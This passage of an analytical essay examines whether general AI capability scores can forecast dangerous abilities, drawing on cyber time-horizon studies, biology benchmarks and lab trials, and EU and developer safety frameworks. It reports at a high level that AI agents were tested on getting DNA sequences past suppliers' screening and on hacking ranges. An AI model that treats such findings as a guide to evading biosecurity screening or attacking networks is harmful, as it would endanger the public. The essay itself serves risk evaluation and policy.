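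Knowledge of a hazard also differs from practical skill. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the questions (70.5%) but solved the fewest exercises (7 of 40), while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest on the questions (61.4%) and solved the most exercises (11). Four models and a difference of four exercises are weak evidence of a reversal, particularly as gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the task. Llama 4 Maverick also completed the largest average share of steps on another set of exercises, in which the testers supplied hints. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat scores on cybersecurity questions as a measure of hacking ability.

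### The jump in cyber ability in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures practical hacking skill with time horizons, much as METR does for software. It estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of the exercises and experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of exercise at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

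In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models tested later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, "substantially exceeded both" trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

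The ECI rose much more steadily. The best score went from about 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, then to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose about 15 points a year in both periods, though Epoch AI's revised figures show a somewhat faster rise in the second. Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear. This contrast may seem to show that cyber ability has pulled away from general capability.

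The two trends do not establish this, because they are in different units. Each doubling of METR's time horizon corresponds to roughly 5 ECI points, so the ECI's steady rise of 14 points a year implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. AISI estimates 4.2 months from METR's software data. If results on hacking exercises follow the general score in about the same way, the ECI's steady rise and a cyber horizon that doubles every 4.7 months are nearly the same rate of progress.

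The two models that beat the cyber trend may have beaten the general trend as well. Suppose the ECI trend predicts a score of 155 for a model's release month, and the model scores 165. The extra 10 points correspond to two doublings of the cyber horizon, so the model's horizon should be four times what the cyber trend predicts for that month. It would be more than nine months ahead of the cyber trend, even though it was no better at hacking than its general score implied.

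The size of the jump is also hard to measure. AISI's longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, so AISI can't reliably set an upper limit on either model's horizon. AISI capped each model at 2.5 million tokens per task because success rates without a cap were too high to calculate a horizon.

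Such limits greatly affect the measured horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The larger token limit alone added 1.8 doublings, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus found for models since 2024, one doubling every 5.7 months.

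### Comparing cyber and general scores for the same models

To find out whether cyber ability has diverged, an analyst needs both kinds of score for the same models:

1. Calculate each model's general score from benchmarks that do not involve hacking.
2. Fit a line that predicts cyber results from general scores, using the older models.
3. Check whether the newer models lie further above the line than the older ones typically do.
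4. Repeat the fit with release date included, since both kinds of score rise over time.

Nobody appears to have published this test with a reasonable number of recent models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) comes closest. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber ECI, on which Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). These figures compare each model's cyber score with the trend for its release date, not with its general score, so the problem of the two trends remains.

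Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* puts cyber results on the general scale. A model with a Cyber ECI of 165 and a general ECI of 160 is better at hacking than its overall results suggest. But the method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can detect a jump by one model or one developer, but not a slow divergence between cyber ability and everything else.

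Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much better. The early version has a Cyber ECI score but no general ECI score, so nobody can use the index to check whether the model's general capability rose by a similar amount between versions.

Data from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allow a very small version of the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives five models' scores on two cyber benchmarks and seven others (two on software, two on science and three on mathematics). The cyber benchmarks are CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, and ExploitBench, in which models try to build attacks on known flaws in a web browser's code.

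| Model | Average of the seven other tests (%) | CTF-Archive (%) | ExploitBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 91.1 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.8 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.9 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.1 | 39.3 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.5 | 32 (estimated) | No score |

The average has a correlation of 0.96 with CTF-Archive and 0.94 with ExploitBench. On CTF-Archive, Mythos Preview scored 3 points below a straight line fitted to the results, and GPT-5.5 scored about 7 above it. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was 5 points above the line and GPT-5.5 about 7 below. Neither model was consistently better at hacking than expected from its other scores.

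Five models are too few to settle the matter, and their own scores helped determine the line used to judge them. More than half of the spread in the average comes from one software test, PortBench, and software skill is closely related to hacking. Without the two software tests, the correlation with CTF-Archive stays above 0.99, but the correlation with ExploitBench falls to 0.78. The models' averages in science and mathematics differ by only about 3 points, so even the CTF-Archive correlation is partly due to chance. The figures do show that a large jump in cyber results is compatible with a close relationship between cyber and general scores.

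The same issue arose again on 1 December 2026, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. General scores had also jumped, as the latest ECI record was set within weeks of this news.

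### How far open models trail in hacking

Governments also want to know when dangerous abilities will reach open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's monitoring. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the gap by matching open models to older closed models with similar results. On short hacking exercises, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models released 4 months earlier. On cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier. During most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

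AISI warns that it tested only cyber capabilities and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn." An instrumentalist might find this too strict, because if hacking and biology scores correlate across models, a short lag in one is some evidence of a short lag in the other. But AISI's results don't show whether those scores correlate, so extending its finding to biology would require other evidence. A developer might have concentrated on programming, which would help its model with hacking far more than with virology.

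CAISI's results allow a limited check on whether a model's overall lag predicts its cyber lag. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was 6 months older, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4 months older. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about 8 months overall. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by 5 months on short exercises, but on the cyber ranges the model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and was not among the best at hacking even when new.

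Forecasting from the overall lag would therefore have underestimated both models on short exercises by two or three months. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a three-month error means the actual horizon is about 1.6 times as long as expected. On the cyber ranges, the same forecast would have been roughly right for DeepSeek V4 Pro and slightly too high for GLM-5.2. The comparison is rough because the two agencies used different tests, and CAISI's overall score appears to include its cyber benchmarks, which would bring the lags closer together.

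The difference between short exercises and ranges may come from something other than hacking skill. AISI notes that a model could stall on a range because it can't get past a particular security obstacle, or because it can't sustain a long plan. The second would be a shared bottleneck of the kind process overlap theory describes.

### From hacking exercises to real attacks

In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. However, each model started with access to the network, and no defenders tried to stop it, so even a perfect forecast of results on these tests would not predict cybercrime.

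Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out what else an estimate of harm requires. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

A cyber range gives some information about the probability of success, although Anterola and colleagues say it does not directly estimate success in real operations. The number of attempts depends on who can use the model and on the developer's safeguards. Two models with identical hazard scores could therefore lead to very different amounts of harm if one is open-weight and the other is available only to a few vetted companies.

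Real use gives some evidence, but the results depend on both the model's ability and the effort people put into using it. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious software flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined.

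These figures measure the ability to find flaws, which is distinct from the ability to exploit them. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear advance in building working attacks but is unsure how much better it is at finding weaknesses on a fixed budget. A hazard score that combines both abilities could rise sharply even if only one had improved.

### High biology scores and a laboratory trial

Models do very well on written biology tests. AISI reports that they have far surpassed people with PhDs on its private biology questions, which include experiment design and laboratory techniques. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work, the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%.

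Models also do well on some practical tasks at a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on designing DNA fragments, getting sequences past DNA suppliers' screening, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. They were weakest at evading the screening, for which no published method exists. A robot following instructions from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled the intended DNA in all three laboratory runs, after a human assistant had passed error messages back to the model.

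General scores miss some systems relevant to dangerous abilities. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, could not attempt most of the index's benchmarks. Yet researchers used it and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked.

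The main evidence on whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 novices tasks that model parts of making a virus from genetic material, and gave some of them access to AI models from mid-2025. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. Chan and colleagues add that the AI group made modestly more progress through the intermediate steps.

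This contrasts sharply with the written scores, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit. If the groups were nearly equal in size, 4 of 77 people with AI finished, compared with 5 of 76 without it. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, so the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. A trial would need about 640 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

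The low completion rates also suggest why a large advantage on one test can make little difference to the final outcome. Suppose a procedure has five steps, and a novice who reaches any step has a 55% chance of completing it. The chance of finishing is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. If an AI model raises the chance at one step to 95%, perhaps because that step depends on knowledge the model can put into words, the chance of finishing rises only to about 9%. If the other steps depend on manual skill, a written test provides no information about whether the novice will complete them.

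Other studies found larger benefits, mostly in work done on a screen. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's findings that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help and that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. A written plan is closer to real harm than an exam answer, but a person still has to carry it out.

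Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their harm calculation to biology and concluded that the available evidence is too thin to set a numerical threshold. The general score cannot make up for that shortage, because predicting how many novices would succeed with a stronger model requires completion rates at several levels of general capability, and Hong and colleagues' trial provides them for roughly one. The best models of mid-2025 scored about 147 to 150 on the ECI, and the record is now 174, but no comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026 seems to have appeared.

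## What each reading permits one to say about an untested dangerous ability

If a model hasn't been tested for a dangerous ability, a developer or regulator may still infer from its general capability score that it probably has or probably lacks that ability. This inference requires some connection between the score and the ability. To support it, an instrumentalist can point to a record of past results, while a realist hopes to find a cause.

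### What a general score leaves open

Evaluators cannot use the equation behind the ECI to predict a score on a task that no model has attempted, because they know neither the task's difficulty D nor its slope α. They can estimate only a model's capability C, which Ho and colleagues put at about 2.6 for GPT-5.

Suppose the slope α is 2 and a model's capability C is 2.6. If a task's difficulty D is 2.1, then α(C − D) is 1 and the model should score about 73%. If D is 3.6, then α(C − D) is −2 and the model should score about 12%. With a slope of 0.5, the scores would be about 56% and 38%. C is the same in all four cases, so we can't tell from C alone whether the model can do the task.

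Early results on the task may not help much if every model does badly. A score of 2% puts a model 1.9 units below the task's difficulty if the slope is 2, but 1.0 unit below if the slope is 4. At the 0.55 units of progress a year that Ho and colleagues measured, models would reach 50% in about three and a half years with the gentler slope and under two years with the steeper one. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks because most of the results lie on the flat part of the curve. The same mistake with a dangerous task would make the ability seem further off than it is.

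Under the equation, a model with a higher C has a higher expected score on any task with a positive slope, even if D and α are unknown. So if thorough tests show that a model with a C of 2.6 almost always fails a task, a model with a C of 2.4 should almost always fail it too. But this holds only if one number determines a model's expected scores. The filtering experiment produced models with nearly equal general performance but very different hazardous knowledge, and a specialised model such as Evo 2 can be dangerous despite a very low general score.

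### The instrumentalist's forecast and its error range

An instrumentalist can say more about X if other models have already taken a test of it. Suppose their test results have a correlation of 0.8 with their general scores, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a new model has a general score of 1, the best forecast of its test result is 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. General scores account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in test results, and the remaining 36% gives the forecast a typical error of √0.36, or 0.6. About 90% of results should fall within 1.645 × 0.6 of the forecast, which gives a range from about −0.2 (slightly below average) to 1.8 (nearly two standard deviations above average).

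Developers usually want to know whether a model has passed some level of danger. If that level is 1.5, it is 0.7 above the forecast, or 1.17 times the typical error, so the model has about a 12% chance of reaching it. The table repeats the calculation for other general scores and for a weaker correlation.

| General score | Chance of reaching 1.5 if the correlation is 0.8 | Chance if the correlation is 0.4 |
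|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.006% | 1.9% |
| 0 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 57% | 22% |

For a model one standard deviation above the mean, the two correlations give almost the same probability of the dangerous ability, but for a model one standard deviation below it, the weaker correlation gives a probability about 300 times as high. A forecaster who is wrong about the correlation will therefore make the largest proportional errors about weak models, which are the ones developers would most like to leave untested. These small probabilities also depend on the scores being normally distributed, which is hard to check so far from the average.

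The range applies only to models and tests like those in the record, and a model with the highest score yet is at the edge of that record. Suppose evaluators fitted the line to 20 models and the new one is three standard deviations above their mean. Even if the line stays straight that far out, uncertainty about its position and slope multiplies the typical error by √(1 + 1/20 + 9/19), or about 1.23. That figure does not account for the possibility that the line bends, or that a developer removes the relevant documents from the training data.

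If no model has taken a test of a dangerous ability, the instrumentalist has to forecast it from a correlation found on tests that seem similar. The forecast then depends on a judgement of similarity that no one can check against existing results.

### What evidence of a trait would add

A realist wants grounds for extending the forecast to unfamiliar models and tasks, much as Hausman's car buyer could learn from a worn part how the car would behave on an unfamiliar road. This takes evidence that a general trait exists and that X depends on it. Showing that the trait exists is not enough, since a laboratory procedure might depend mostly on facts that a filter can remove. Borsboom and colleagues argued that a factor found across people may not describe how any one person works. The same may be true of models, so the evidence should include experiments that change the trait within a model.

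A realist also needs different evidence to infer that a model has X than to infer that it lacks X, and neither kind of evidence establishes the other conclusion. To infer that a model has X, the realist must show that enough of the trait, together with what the model already knows, is sufficient for X, whereas to infer that it lacks X, they must show that X is impossible without the trait.

Even proof that the factor is a real trait would not make the forecast more precise. If X had a loading of 0.8 on that trait, 36% of its variation would still come from other sources, and the 90% range for a model one standard deviation above the mean on the trait would still run from −0.2 to 1.8. The realist would, however, gain a reason to apply that range to models unlike any in the record.

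A realist who lacks this evidence can still use the correlation between past scores to forecast X, as an instrumentalist can, because the correlation is a fact whether or not a trait produced it. On a strict view, a score that measures no real trait tells us nothing about a model's capability, so nobody should infer X from it, but this forecast relies only on the correlation. The realist just has to avoid saying that the model will probably do X *because* it is generally capable.

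Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) support this division of labour in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They regard the causal account of validity as a view about what exists and Kane's account as a view about which inferences the evidence supports, and consider the two complementary. So realists and instrumentalists can make the same forecast for familiar models, while neither has good grounds for a confident forecast about unfamiliar ones. A realist may still be quicker to ask whether the old correlation came from company budgets and could therefore disappear.

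Freiesleben and Zezulka also set out what each wider inference from a benchmark score requires. Generalizing to more data of the same kind requires a large enough random sample that the developers did not use in training. Generalizing to other benchmarks requires evidence that performance is stable across them, and generalizing to a broad task also requires an argument that the benchmark captures what matters about the task.

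The main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. On other image collections, scores also dropped sharply while rankings stayed stable. This is a problem for claims about danger, which usually concern an absolute level. Someone who wants to know whether a model can guide a novice through a procedure learns little from its ranking above another model, unless testers have already established what the other model can do.

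### Four claims and the evidence behind them

People draw at least four different conclusions about X from a general score, and these need different amounts of support.

| Claim | What an instrumentalist needs | What a realist needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test this model further | Some past link between general scores and similar hazard tests | The same link, or a plausible reason why X might depend on a general trait |
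| Assume X until tests show otherwise | A forecast that gives X a real chance, and a high cost of missing it | The same, without proof of a trait |
| X is absent | Accurate forecasts for similar models, with X far outside the error range | Evidence that X requires the trait and that this model has too little of it |
| X will appear by a certain date | An estimate of X's difficulty and a trend that is likely to continue | Evidence that whatever raises the trait will also raise X |

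A developer can justify a decision to test a model or restrict access to it without believing that the model has the dangerous ability. But saying that the model lacks the ability is a factual claim, and people may drop other precautions because of it.

A model's failure on a direct test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability unless the testers tried hard enough to elicit it. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar case from sociology, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers submitted 160 statistical models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best prediction of material hardship scored 0.23. Before concluding that life outcomes are unpredictable, one would have to rule out that the researchers had too little data, tried too narrow a range of methods or were missing information about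 the families. Likewise, an AI model that fails a hazard test might have succeeded with better instructions, more time or another tool.

The date when models might gain a dangerous ability is hard to predict because it depends on the task's unknown difficulty. If the slope is 2 and capability rises by 0.55 units a year, the best models would reach 50% success on the easier task from the first example about 11 months before their capability reaches 2.6, and on the harder task about 22 months after. If a dangerous use requires 80% success, each date is 15 months later. Uncertainty about the pace of progress matters less. Across the 95% range that Ho and colleagues give for that pace, the 50% date for the harder task falls between 18 and 27 months after capability reaches 2.6.

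### Acting when errors have unequal costs

Missing a danger can be far worse than running an unnecessary test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model with X and no safeguards would cost 1,000 units, strict safeguards would cost 50, and a test would cost 1. If the safeguards and the test always work, the test is worthwhile when the chance of X is above 0.1% (1/1,000), and using the safeguards while waiting for the result is worthwhile when the chance is above 5% (50/1,000).

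With a correlation of 0.8, a model one standard deviation above the mean has a 12% chance of X and needs both. An average model has a 0.6% chance and needs only the test. A model one standard deviation below the mean has a 0.006% chance and needs neither. But if the developer thinks the correlation is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, the below-average model's chance of X rises to about 1%, and it needs the test too.

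This supports the instrumentalist's reply that one can justify precaution without realism, since the calculation uses probabilities and how bad the outcomes would be, but no claim about traits. A realist can answer that an unprecedented model has no record, so the probability for it has to come from beliefs about causes. That is true, but uncertainty about causes is usually a reason to test, so both readings often lead to the same practical advice.

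Precaution can justify treating a model as dangerous, but it cannot show that the model is safe. If developers assumed the worst about every model, the general score would play no part in the decision.

An instrumentalist faces a further problem with catastrophic harms, because a record of forecasts must be checked against outcomes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that other dangerous industries improved by learning from accidents, whereas some AI harms could be irreversible or global. The record therefore has to come from hazard tests and small trials, which is one reason to run them on models likely to pass as well as those likely to fail.

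Instrumentalists can also object that direct tests rest on constructs. An examiner who asks a model to correct a laboratory procedure still has to infer whether the answers would help someone in a real laboratory. The objection is sound, but a direct test usually leaves less to infer. If a hazard test correlates at 0.95 with the real ability, the 90% range around its forecast is about half a standard deviation either way, compared with about one standard deviation for a general score that correlates at 0.8. A direct test can also detect a gap left by filtered training data, which a general score would miss.

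### The EU's presumption from computing power

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators may assess with benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, the criteria for designation include the model's number of parameters, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

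The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This presumption infers general capability from the amount of computation and does not extend to any particular dangerous ability. It mainly requires the developer to assess the model, so it amounts to the claim that someone should test further. If the presumption is wrong, the developer does some unnecessary work, and the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission's guidelines allow organisations to contest it.

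The Act is right not to treat a model below the threshold as harmless, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, although their estimates range from no reduction to a factor of 50. At a factor of six, a model trained just below the threshold would match one that needed about 200 times as much computation three years earlier.

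The threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act, assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. To deal with both problems, the Act requires the Commission to change the threshold or add benchmarks when necessary.

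### Models that the Code treats as similarly safe

The Code requires much more direct evidence than the Act's presumption does. Before releasing a covered model, a signatory must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. During development, it must also run lighter tests at set points, which it may define by training compute, time or stage. A general quantity determines when to test, and the tests provide the evidence about danger.

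The Code relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify for a given risk, a model has to satisfy several conditions in comparison with a safe reference model:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general capability or on benchmarks specific to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
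- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, and leaves a safety margin for missing information and measurement error.

A model that qualifies does not need an independent outside evaluation for that risk, and its developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer may not need to publish summaries of its safety documents.

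These provisions rely on the comparison that doesn't require knowing a task's difficulty. The developer argues that an earlier model was acceptably safe and that the new one is no more capable, so it is acceptably safe too. The Code requires risk-specific benchmarks as well as general ones, so a single general score isn't sufficient. An instrumentalist can accept this requirement because two kinds of evidence usually predict better than one, and a realist can accept it because it doesn't assume that one trait determines everything. Both should ask whether the short benchmarks cover the skills that the dangerous task requires.

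The reference model's safety is less certain than the comparison with it. A developer can use a model as a reference if it completed the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. In either case, the developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. For an older model, having no such grounds may mean only that nobody has found a problem. Small increases could also accumulate. If each new model exceeded its reference by 0.05 units and then became the reference for the next, ten steps would add 0.5 units, or almost a year of progress at the measured rate.

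Another exemption has a looser condition. The Code does not require a developer to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. If every relevant capability must be inferior, the exemption is reasonable, because a thief would gain little. If an overall comparison is enough, a model that is weaker in general but better at hacking could go unprotected.

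The Code is more careful about dates. For each risk with defined tiers, developers have to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier their models have reached so far. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. An instrumentalist could defend a forecast in this form, particularly as the Code also tells developers to consider the past accuracy of similar assessments when they set safety margins.

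### How developers use general capability

A policy template on METR's website lets developers well behind the frontier do less testing. They may regard a model as safe from catastrophic misuse if its general capability is below a threshold, such as the frontier of early 2024, and it also scores well below that period's best models and human experts on hazard benchmarks that are cheap to run. This amounts to claiming that the model lacks dangerous abilities. The claim is reasonable for ordinary language models, because other people have had years to study models of that strength, but it would be weak for a specialised biological model.

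METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies xAI and Magic as unusual in relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Companies may also define the same danger differently. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk concerns what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's concerns the additional harm expected from the model. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, and no single correlation between general scores and "dangerous cyber ability" would apply to both thresholds.

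Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with standard safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for dangerous ones. Whether that distance is good evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability depends on how the company measures it. A large gap on a biology test is direct evidence about biology, but a large gap in general score is evidence only through the correlation between general score and biology ability. Anterola and colleagues note that Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, has no cyber threshold.

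The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July is organised around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, and provides for external review. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 uses several kinds of inference. The company rates the risk from the model's own misaligned behaviour as very low, on the grounds that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low, and that tests found no new concerning tendencies. The comparison with Fable 5 resembles the Code's comparison with a reference model. The additional tests matter because general capability gives little information about how a model is inclined to behave.

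Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having the lower of two levels of ability in chemical and biological weapons, the level that concerns weapons that already exist. This is a precaution and does not require proof that the model has the ability. For automated AI research, the company claims that the model is not close to replacing its research staff. This claim does not have to rest on a general score, because the company can compare the model with the work its staff do.

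Anthropic has also used a general index to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an internal version that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, so its values can't be compared with the public ones. The company fits one straight line to scores before a chosen model and another to scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview included, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86.

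A bend like this is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show the cause, which could be AI doing research, more computing power or a new idea. In a passage quoted in a forum thread started by andsoitis, Anthropic apparently traces the bend to specific advances by human researchers and adds that its size varied considerably with the data and method. If the quotation is accurate, the index prompted Anthropic to look for separate evidence about the cause. Both readings allow this use.

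Anterola and colleagues want to use such a break in the trend as a common threshold for automated AI research. They would measure progress, set a baseline rate and check whether a new model departs from it. Outsiders could apply this rule more easily than a company's private tests. But as a test of whether AI can do research, it could raise false alarms when humans make a breakthrough, and it would detect the ability only after its effects appeared in the scores.

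General scores might also prompt developers to look for dangers nobody has named. Stelling and colleagues rated 12 companies' safety frameworks and found that most scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. If an ability has no test, an instrumentalist cannot forecast it and a realist cannot show that it depends on a trait, but either can still treat an unusually large rise in the general score as a reason for open-ended testing. The Code already requires such testing as part of its full assessment.

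### From two benchmarks to a whole cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate harm from test scores, and it does not use a general score. It models nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. To estimate the chance of success, it divides the attack into steps from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.

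The estimates of AI's effect draw on only two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which both test hacking skill. Experts judge how a model that can solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty would change each part of an attack. Nine cybersecurity specialists did this for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the full set of scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models in place of the experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the estimates to produce a range for the total harm.

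In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. The estimates rose further for an imagined system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. AI appeared to help most with gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The human experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. They also disagreed more about the number of attacks and the damage than about the chance of success. The language models' estimates were lower and more confident than the human experts' estimates, and the difference in estimated total risk grew with task difficulty.

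Here, experts use performance on two benchmarks to estimate success at steps that neither benchmark tests. An instrumentalist would want a record showing that such expert judgements have been accurate, and a realist would want evidence that the skills behind the benchmark scores also produce success at each step. The model does not yet have either kind of support. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

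Small errors in these judgements can also compound. If an attack has five steps and experts give each an 80% chance of success, they would put the whole attack's chance at about 33%. If the true figure is 70% for each step, the chance is about 17%. Because all the estimates depend on the same two benchmarks, they may all be too high or all too low, in which case the errors would not cancel out.

Estimates of the harm are uncertain even before accounting for AI. Anterola and colleagues, who use the same general method, start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Still, a model of this kind is easier to check than a bare statement that a highly capable system is probably dangerous, because a critic can identify the step where an estimate seems wrong and evaluators can design a test for it.
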